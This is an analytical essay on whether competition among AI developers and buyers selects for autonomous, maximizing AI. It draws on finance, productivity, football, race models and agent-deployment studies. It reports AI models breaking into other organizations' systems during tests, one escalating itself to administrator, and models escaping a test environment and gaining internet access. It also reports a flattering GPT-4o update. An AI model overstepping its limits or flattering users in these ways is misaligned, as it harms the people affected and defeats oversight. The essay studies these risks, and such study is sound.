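Suppose a coin is fair, and Anna knows it, while Ben thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. If they are equally patient, Anna ends up with all the wealth. But if Ben is more patient, with a *β* of 0.98 to Anna's 0.95, his index is −0.041 and hers is −0.051, so he ends up with all the wealth and prices reflect his mistake. If nobody in a market of equally patient investors has correct beliefs, the one closest to the truth wins. Alchian described the same limit, that selection can't produce a better forecaster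 than the best one taking part.

The index also shows how slowly this can happen. If Anna and Ben are equally patient and bet on one coin toss a year, Ben's wealth relative to Anna's falls by about 2% a year on average. Starting with half of their combined wealth, he would take about 225 years to fall to 1%. If he believed the chance of heads was 55%, he would take more than 900 years. With 250 tosses a year, his 60% belief would cost him nearly everything in less than a year. In a 2008 study of natural selection in financial markets, the economist Hongjun Yan also found that markets remove mistaken investors very slowly.

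When markets are incomplete, better beliefs can even be a disadvantage. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor correctly expects an asset to double in value each period, while an optimist expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The two start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the well-informed investor has only 2.5% of their combined wealth. Spending more now is still the best choice for her.

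She can't bet against the optimist, because the asset is the only thing for sale. In a similar but more complicated example, Blume and Easley show that she would win if the market also offered a security that let her profit from his mistake. They built the example to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often such cases occur. But real markets are not complete, because nobody can insure against or bet on everything that might happen to a business.

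### Productivity and fourth downs

If competition quickly removed firms that do badly, firms in the same industry should be about equally efficient. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) reviews evidence that they differ widely. Within narrow US manufacturing industries, a plant that is more productive than 90% of the others makes, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant that is more productive than only 10%. In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one.

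Fox and Smeets find an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries. *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*, a data series from the US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also describes large and persistent productivity gaps between businesses, even in narrowly defined industries.

These gaps are only an indirect measure of how far firms are from maximizing. A plant with old machines may be doing the best it can with them. Researchers also usually measure output by revenue, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive. But some of the gap surely comes from bad management that competition has not yet corrected.

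Selection operates in these industries. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. This finding supports Alchian's modest claim about the direction of change. It gives much less support to Friedman's claim that survivors behave like maximizers, because many survivors are about half as productive as others in their industry.

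Plants also change position in the productivity ranking. A plant's productivity lead typically shrinks to 60–80% of its size after a year. At that rate, 8–33% would remain after five years. Weak plants can survive for years over that period, but selection has little time to act on any one plant's advantage before the ranking changes.

Professional American football offers a clearer test of maximization, because everybody agrees on the objective and can see the decisions. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it has failed after three, it usually kicks the ball, either to try for three points or to make the other team start farther back. It can instead use the fourth down to try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the other team gets the ball where the play ended.

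In 2006 the economist David Romer published an analysis of these decisions in the National Football League. He used plays from the first quarter, when teams have little reason to worry about the clock, to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. He concluded that teams kicked far too often. When going for it was the better choice on average, they kicked about nine times out of ten.

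This happened in a very competitive industry with highly paid experts and plenty of data. But football teams compete for wins without facing much selection. A team that loses every game stays in the league, gets its share of the television money, and picks new players early. Coaches do lose their jobs, but each fourth-down decision has only a small effect on the chance of winning. People are also more likely to blame a coach for a failed gamble than for a routine kick. So a coach who wants to keep his job may have good reason not to maximize his team's chance of winning.

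Teams have since become much bolder on fourth down, especially from the late 2010s on. By then many employed analysts, and anyone could look up the estimated odds for a given situation. The league has had the same 32 teams since 2002, so bolder play spread mainly because coaches learned from these calculations and from one another.

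## How competition among AI developers meets the conditions

Few companies build the most capable AI models. They watch one another closely, and a bad year seldom puts one out of business. They copy each other's methods quickly, so the inheritance condition is largely met, but the other conditions hold only in part. The best-known formal model of their rivalry is about caution rather than maximizing.

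### A few similar companies

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, and said Google might soon catch up. Meta and several Chinese companies are also competing. Even a generous count gives about a dozen serious developers, far fewer than the endless supply of newcomers in Luo's model.

Their products are also much alike. Each company trains a network to predict text, improves it with reinforcement learning, and sells it both as a chatbot and as an agent that writes software. No company has offered a tool AI at the leaders' scale, so the lack of a leading tool AI isn't evidence that agents drove tools out of the market.

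It isn't clear that any of the competing systems is close to a maximizer either. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to make itself an administrator, then changed system settings. But Mills (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. A system can take alarming steps to complete one task without pursuing a single objective across all its tasks. Models do differ in how persistent they are, though, and selection could act on that difference.

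The most developed proposal for a different kind of system is Scientist AI, from the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing up what all the theories imply:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory).

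Suppose someone asks whether a proposed action will cause serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 70% probability of being right, the chance of harm is 1%. Under another, which has a 30% probability, it is 40%. The system's answer would be the weighted average, 12.7%, rather than the 1% given by the more likely theory alone. The system would also treat a human statement as evidence that someone said it, rather than as something to imitate, so that it doesn't pick up human goals along with human knowledge.

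Bengio suggests using Scientist AI to do research and to check agents' actions, blocking any that are too likely to cause harm. As a checker, it wouldn't have to outcompete agents, since companies could buy both. But the autonomy claim still holds in that case, because the agent acts without a person's approval.

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with about $30 million from donors, to build Scientist AI. The plan was to show that the method works, starting with openly available models, and then persuade governments or companies to pay for larger versions. He thought Scientist AI would have to be at least as smart as the agents it checked. That is hard to achieve with $30 million, an amount OpenAI expects to use up about every six hours in 2026. Scientist AI therefore adds variety to AI research, but it has so far added little variety to the market.

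### How quickly methods spread

OpenAI expects advanced capabilities to spread quickly, writing in a cybersecurity plan that "techniques spread, competitors adapt, research gaps narrow". One example is its own reasoning model o1, which it released in September 2024 without explaining the training in detail. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and a description of the training.

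People carry methods between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta hired a number of OpenAI's researchers in 2025.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computers can run an exact copy. If the weights are secret, a rival can still train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. Distillation copies what a model does on the questions asked, but may not copy how it decides. It therefore spreads skills well but might not pass on a tendency to maximize.

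When rivals copy quickly, a design can also spread through the whole market without its inventor coming to dominate. Suppose a company with 20% of the market finds a design that gives it a 50% growth advantage, and its rivals take one quarter to copy the design. The company's share rises to 27% and then levels off, because all its rivals now use the design too.

### Growing on investors' money

OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, while it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In a market that rewards success with growth, a developer would instead expand by earning more than it spends.

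The gap has since widened. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the company's finances, puts OpenAI's cash burn at $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% above an earlier forecast, and at another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is about $35 billion, so it is using about $1.30 of outside money for every dollar it takes in from customers.

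Anthropic's finances are stronger. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that it had about $3.45 billion left after running costs and investment. But it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, about 35 times that surplus, including much of the $65 billion it had raised in May. It has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing and can't cancel 70% of that amount, which equals more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

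Anthropic then went public in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, slightly more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Other reports put Anthropic's proceeds at more than $100 billion. Google has a different financial cushion, since it can pay for AI with profits from search advertising.

Companies like these, which have grown on outside money, are the exception that Friedman allowed. While the money lasts, investors' beliefs decide which developers grow, and those beliefs may be wrong, as in Blume and Easley's example of the mistaken investor. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core plan Anthropic asked investors to believe in is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anyone who bought shares because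 they believed in this plan was paying for autonomous AI research before knowing how well it would work. This is foresight in the earlier sense, and it could favor autonomy even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Investors respond to results. Citing the *Financial Times*, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that operating losses for the latest quarter were about $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, which would cover little more than five months of its spending at the 2026 rate. An investor in both companies thought their valuations, $1.25 trillion and about $1.4 trillion, were much too close together. So success brings growth, but with a delay of years, during which a developer can make many expensive mistakes.

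Even when a developer fails, its people and methods usually stay in the industry. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a friendly chatbot. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its founders, and paid to use its models. Inflection was a loser in Alchian's terms, but much of its expertise carried on at Microsoft.

### When the leader keeps changing

The ranking of developers changes too often for any of them to build a lead slowly. Anthropic led in June, but Mowshowitz writes that customers then disliked several of its models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which he considered slow for the company.

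These reversals matter less to the competition argument than they seem to. When customers move from Anthropic to OpenAI, they move from one company's agents to another's, so agents keep their lead over tools even if the leading company changes every quarter. But the reversals make it hard to know which trait attracts customers. If Astra gained customers, that could have been because it was more persistent, cheaper or better at some kinds of programming, and a rival trying to imitate its success might copy the wrong trait.

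### Pauses and withheld models

In a strong enough competition, a developer that gave up an advantage for safety would soon lose its place. Several events at OpenAI in 2026 tested this claim. In July, its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of its next model until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities.

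OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It also required that other AI systems monitor its models as they worked, which added about 20% to the computing used for the monitored work.

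Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause because its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping". By 11 September, five weeks after the first warning about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had launched the model and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using it, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

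OpenAI paused a second time because of a longer list of problems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

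That delay is the clearest case of a developer refusing a trait that developers should want if the competition argument is right. But OpenAI only postponed the release and did not give up on persistent models. Its head of safety systems said only that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI paused without a secure lead over Anthropic, which counts against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible. But pausing may also have helped it compete. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several of its senior safety staff had already gone.

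Anthropic has given up customers as well as time. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company lost federal business in February after refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its revenue kept growing very fast. A company with that much demand and investor money can afford to turn away a large customer, but one short of cash might not be able to.

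Permanently withholding a model from the public would show more restraint than any pause. In August, Axios quoted Altman saying that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and noted that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first. Releasing a model to partners first slows its public release but does not withhold it permanently.

A developer that withholds a model loses sales but may keep the advantage of having it. If Anthropic is right that AI research by AI will decide which developer wins, a powerful model may be worth more to the company as an internal tool than as a product. Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, but customers can't reward or reject it, so managers and researchers would select which of its traits to keep.

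So the events of 2026 show that leading developers can withstand delays of weeks, extra computing costs and some lost sales, but not that a developer would permanently give up a capability its rivals were using.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also weakened their promises to hold back. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made little sense to be the only company bound by one while competitors were racing ahead. Mowshowitz similarly reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down as part of an industry-wide agreement, but not by itself.

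OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of models with dangerous capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can also reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

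This is good evidence that developers think about their rivals when they set safety rules. It is weaker evidence that rivalry caused the changes, because a company that wanted to move faster for other reasons would also find it convenient to blame its competitors. The rules also still had some effect, since OpenAI slowed Astra in August partly because its framework required it to. But both companies now favor restraint that binds everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks developers to act collectively and governments to take measures that "shift incentives", which would be unnecessary if the existing incentives were enough.

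### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry affects caution. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

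A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same *s*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *dse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

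*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if that number is more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with *μ*, because when ability matters more, skimping on safety is less likely to decide the race.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. The leader can choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. With *μ* = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows:

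| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities known | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

Here, the race is more dangerous when developers know the rankings, because a leader that knows its lead is small would risk losing it by being careful. Real developers know the rankings only partly, since they can test one another's products but not one another's unreleased models.

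The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down. In reality, precautions can also attract staff and customers. But a company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they may worry less about a catastrophe than the teams in the model do. Nolan notes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a catastrophe.

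A later model includes selection. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues let developers imitate those who do better. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance at normal speed, while unsafe ones advance *v* times as fast but risk losing everything with probability *p*. If the prize for finishing first is large and close, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe, provided that

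1 − 1/*v* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If skipping precautions makes a team 50% faster and the risk is between 33% and 78%, skipping them tends to spread even though the developers as a group would do better with safe development. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to the group, and above 78%, the risk is high enough that safe development tends to spread. When the prize is further away, the benefits of ordinary products along the way matter more, and the result changes.

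Both are formal models of the kind Cowen demanded, but they support the conclusion that competition can make developers careless. Neither model includes the AI's goals. One represents the AI's design as a safety level and the other as a choice between safe and unsafe, so the disaster could come from a maximizer, a buggy trading program or an obedient system in the wrong hands. To support the claim that competition produces maximizers, a modeler would have to add the assumptions that skipping precautions produces systems closer to maximizers and that those systems win races or keep more customers.

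## What buyers reward in deployed agents

Investors can keep a developer in business for years, but buyers strongly influence which of its products spread. Their choices test the competition argument more directly than the race models do, because those models leave out what an AI system does for its customers. In 2025 and 2026, buyers paid for a lot of autonomy, mostly in short stretches and on tasks they had chosen themselves.

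### Coding agents

Programmers were the first large group to hand work over to agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-hosting site GitHub more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. The longest 0.1% of unsupervised stretches of work lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, though they later shortened somewhat. The increase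 was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

This is good evidence for the autonomy claim, but it is not conclusive. If people who dislike unsupervised agents give up on Claude Code after a few tries, automatic approval will be more common among experienced users even if nobody changes their mind. The median stretch of work also lasted only 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models improved over those months, so people may have intervened less because the agent was succeeding more.

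Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the work Claude Code does before it stops). If turns are independent, an experienced user has about a 31% chance of interrupting at least once in a typical four-turn session, compared with 19% for a new user. Experienced users now watch for problems instead of approving actions in advance.

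Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains it to do this, and its user base still doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

### Personal agents

Consumers now have agents of this kind for everyday life. OpenAI announced its version, Dots, in September 2026. According to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the chat. It asks for approval before sensitive actions. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both Dots and Muse, Meta's rival agent, can get access to a user's email, logins and calendar.

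OpenAI and Meta are competing hard for users. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to a lower subscription tier in December. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

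Account sign-ups show that millions of people are willing to try software that acts for them, but not that they use the agent much or are better off with it. The approval step in Dots fits the break-even rule for human review, since a person's attention is most useful when a mistake would be serious.

### Short runs and fixed workflows

Businesses have been more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both carried out between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from 86 agents already in regular or trial use. Of these, 68% ran for at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

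In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, engineers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps medical staff get insurers to approve treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to carry out each step, but it cannot change the overall objective. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a closed environment with strict automatic checks.

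The teams' main reason was reliability. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It will finish a 10-step job correctly 82% of the time but a 50-step job only 36% of the time. A check after every ten steps catches mistakes before the agent builds on them.

Most of these businesses had little reason to remove human review for the sake of speed. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that agents this slow were still ten times faster than people. Gwern's economic argument is therefore weaker here than in stock trading, although the businesses still have to pay the reviewers.

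Some of the products Pan and colleagues studied are tool AIs. One recommends how to deal with problems in a company's computer systems, and engineers carry out the recommendations. Another can read such systems but not change them, and writes bug reports for engineers to review. So companies still build and use tools, even if they call them agents.

Of the respondents who had compared their agent with an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. This is limited support for the autonomy claim because the alternatives were ordinary software and human workers, not an equally capable AI that only gives advice. The respondents were also people who build agents, and many came from the researchers' professional networks.

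How long the limits will last depends on why companies impose them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to models that aren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long. If the agent in the example above made a mistake in 0.2% of steps instead of 2%, it could run for 100 steps with the same 82% chance of success. On this view, the limits will loosen as models improve, and models have improved a lot since the survey. Pan and colleagues think companies could instead keep humans involved as a deliberate design principle.

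Both could be right about different kinds of work. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's code, so a long unsupervised run is fairly easy to check at the end. The insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Better models will make such mistakes rarer, but not necessarily quicker to find.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 prominent agents on a scale from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, while agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often reached levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when an incoming email could start one without anyone's involvement.

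The two sets of findings are compatible, because an agent can have a lot of autonomy and very little choice, as when it runs a fixed three-step workflow unsupervised. The index also can't show whether autonomy attracts customers, since Staufer and colleagues included only products that were already fairly autonomous.

### Assigned tasks and open-ended goals

Staufer and colleagues also required agents in the index to be able to pursue complex goals, such as "make money." But they applied a much easier test, which an agent passed if it could take a general instruction and reliably use its tools at least three times without help. The travel system that books a trip to Lisbon would pass, even though it keeps no plan once the trip is booked. The 30 agents in the index are evidence for the autonomy claim but provide little evidence for the goal claim.

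In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. Sessions had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, so a typical session would involve about 40 actions. Even when Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took only about 16 actions per prompt.

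Buyers in these sessions were mostly paying for a system that finishes an assigned task and stops. But the data exclude sessions that run without a person. Those sessions make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use, and long-term goals would be most likely to appear in them.

Dots may change this, since OpenAI sells them as agents that keep working toward the user's goals. But an agent can run for a long time without planning far ahead. It could watch an inbox for a year and only answer each message. Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models provide a better example of an open-ended objective. Some of the most autonomous activity Anthropic found among them was cryptocurrency trading for profit, although it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. So there is some demand for agents with open-ended goals, but the evidence for the goal claim is thin so far.

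There is even less evidence for the maximizing claim. When people interrupted Claude Code, they most often did so to give it missing information or correct it. The next most common reason, at 17%, was that it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% of cases, they already had enough help to continue alone. An agent that keeps polishing code after the tests pass uses more computing time and gives someone more changes to read. Buyers do want an agent that persists through errors and finishes the job, but a satisficer with a high standard can do that.

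Customers' choice between products may also have little effect on how the underlying models make decisions. Nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A business that switches between products using the same model is choosing different instructions, permissions and connections to other software. Competition would select for a maximizing model only if customers rewarded differences between the models themselves across very different tasks, which none of these studies measured.

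### When a regulator decides

Robotaxi passengers pay for a car that drives itself, and a faster route makes the service better. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering the public driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after cars drove into sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported the rides' gradual return from 29 July.

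The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed part of Route 101, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that they were "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, although the order applied only in California.

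Customers would probably not have done this. Waymo said the closed-road incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A passenger who gets home sooner has little reason to switch companies because a car in another city drove past traffic cones onto a closed road. The construction workers behind the cones had more at stake, and the regulator considered the risk to them, but that risk mostly didn't affect the market because the workers weren't the customers.

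It could also act on every car at once. In terms of the Price equation, this is like designers removing a trait from all the copies. A trait that nobody is allowed to sell can't spread, even if customers strongly prefer it.

But the regulator did not select against autonomy in general. Waymo's cars still drive passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel, and the company can return to the freeways if it proves that the cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, it tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A Waymo that passes will be just as autonomous and more capable. Regulators can be harsher. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, lost both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024,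 citing the cost and growing competition.

This kind of control is easier for cars than for most software. A robotaxi needs a permit and makes its mistakes in public, while a company can usually release a browser agent without anyone's permission. Making developers liable for their agents' mistakes might provide some of the same control. Customers who dislike being asked to approve payments reward a developer for removing that check. If customers also bear the losses from wrong payments, the developer is in the same position as the insurer that counted only its own losses. If the developer has to refund those losses, it has a reason to keep the check or find a cheaper way to prevent the mistakes.

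The law can also protect people who never bought the agent. Staufer and colleagues note that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Users may not care whether an online store can recognize their agent, or may prefer that it can't, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to make it identifiable.

### Consumers and mates

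Cowen returned to selection in March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He compares consumers choosing an AI model with animals or people choosing a mate. In biology, a preference can spread even though it makes life worse for those who have it. His example is women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. Such a man may be a bad partner, but if their sons also sleep around, the woman may have many grandchildren, some of whom will inherit her preference.

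Natural selection can spread a trait that makes people's lives worse if it gives them more grandchildren, but Cowen sees no equivalent in the market for AI. Customers who like a model buy the next version, and their money helps the developer make more like it. This rewards usefulness, but also sycophancy, which means flattering people and agreeing with them. He concludes that consumers' influence on AI is fairly benign, and worries more about what people will do with obedient military systems.

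A preference for cads as mates spreads together with the caddish trait, so the preference can grow even while it does harm. A purchase doesn't normally spread the buyer's tastes in that way, and a disappointed customer can leave. This is a good reason to expect less selfishness from AI selected by consumers than from animals selected by mates.

An AI product could still influence the preferences of the people who choose it. For example, if an assistant taught its users to value constant agreement, they would be more likely to choose an agreeable assistant next time and recommend one to their friends, so the preference and the trait would spread together. Buyers and users can also be different people. A company might choose a customer-service agent because it wears people down until they stop asking for refunds, and those people would have no say in whether the company renewed the contract.

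### Looking useful

Buyers can reward only what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was far too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the model before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

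Users' ratings therefore helped select a trait that was bad for users, without the model intending it. But the episode also supports Cowen's optimism, since people soon noticed the flattery and OpenAI removed the update. Milder flattery is harder to notice and could last much longer.

People can misjudge practical help too. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The misjudgment is more relevant, because programmers who believe a tool makes them faster may well keep paying for it.

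Companies don't always measure much better. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they studied had no formal set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions. Only 39% of the surveyed developers had compared their agent with a person or ordinary software. Even accurate tests don't guarantee that the best product wins. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) found that systems' market shares differed widely from what their accuracy would predict.

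Safety is even harder for buyers to judge. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents in the index had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but only four of them came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A buyer can watch an agent finish a task alone but usually can't find out how often it does something dangerous, so competition for buyers will reward autonomy more reliably than safety.

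Harmful flattery is the best evidence here for the selfishness claim, since it can help a product spread while harming its users. A product can also stay in use because it is hard to replace. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept running old models alongside new ones because it had built its agent around the old models' behavior, and upgrading could break the agent. The old models did nothing to protect themselves, and these studies show no sign that buyers reward AI systems that seek power.

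## Experiments with competing AI agents

It is hard to tell which trait made an AI product spread in a real market. In a simulated market, experimenters can choose what agents are paid for, run the market ten times and read the winners' instructions. But if they also replace bankrupt agents with copies of rich ones, they ensure that successful agents multiply and pass on their traits. The results then show what happens under those conditions, which real markets may not meet.

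### Paying for accuracy or charging for length

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues ran markets of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

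One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote (a token is a word or a piece of one). When an agent's balance fell below zero, it left the market. A new agent took its place, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. If an agent is right a fraction *a* of the time and writes *t* tokens per problem, its average income per round is

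100 − 500 × (1 − *a*) in the first market, and 100 − *t* in the second.

So an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens in the second. The average agent began with 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens, so it lost more than 200 units a round in either market.

Paying for accuracy raised it from 37% to 94% over the 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs. Charging for tokens cut their use from 309 to 160 per problem, but also reduced accuracy from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included instructions like "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "You are a silent calculator" in the second.

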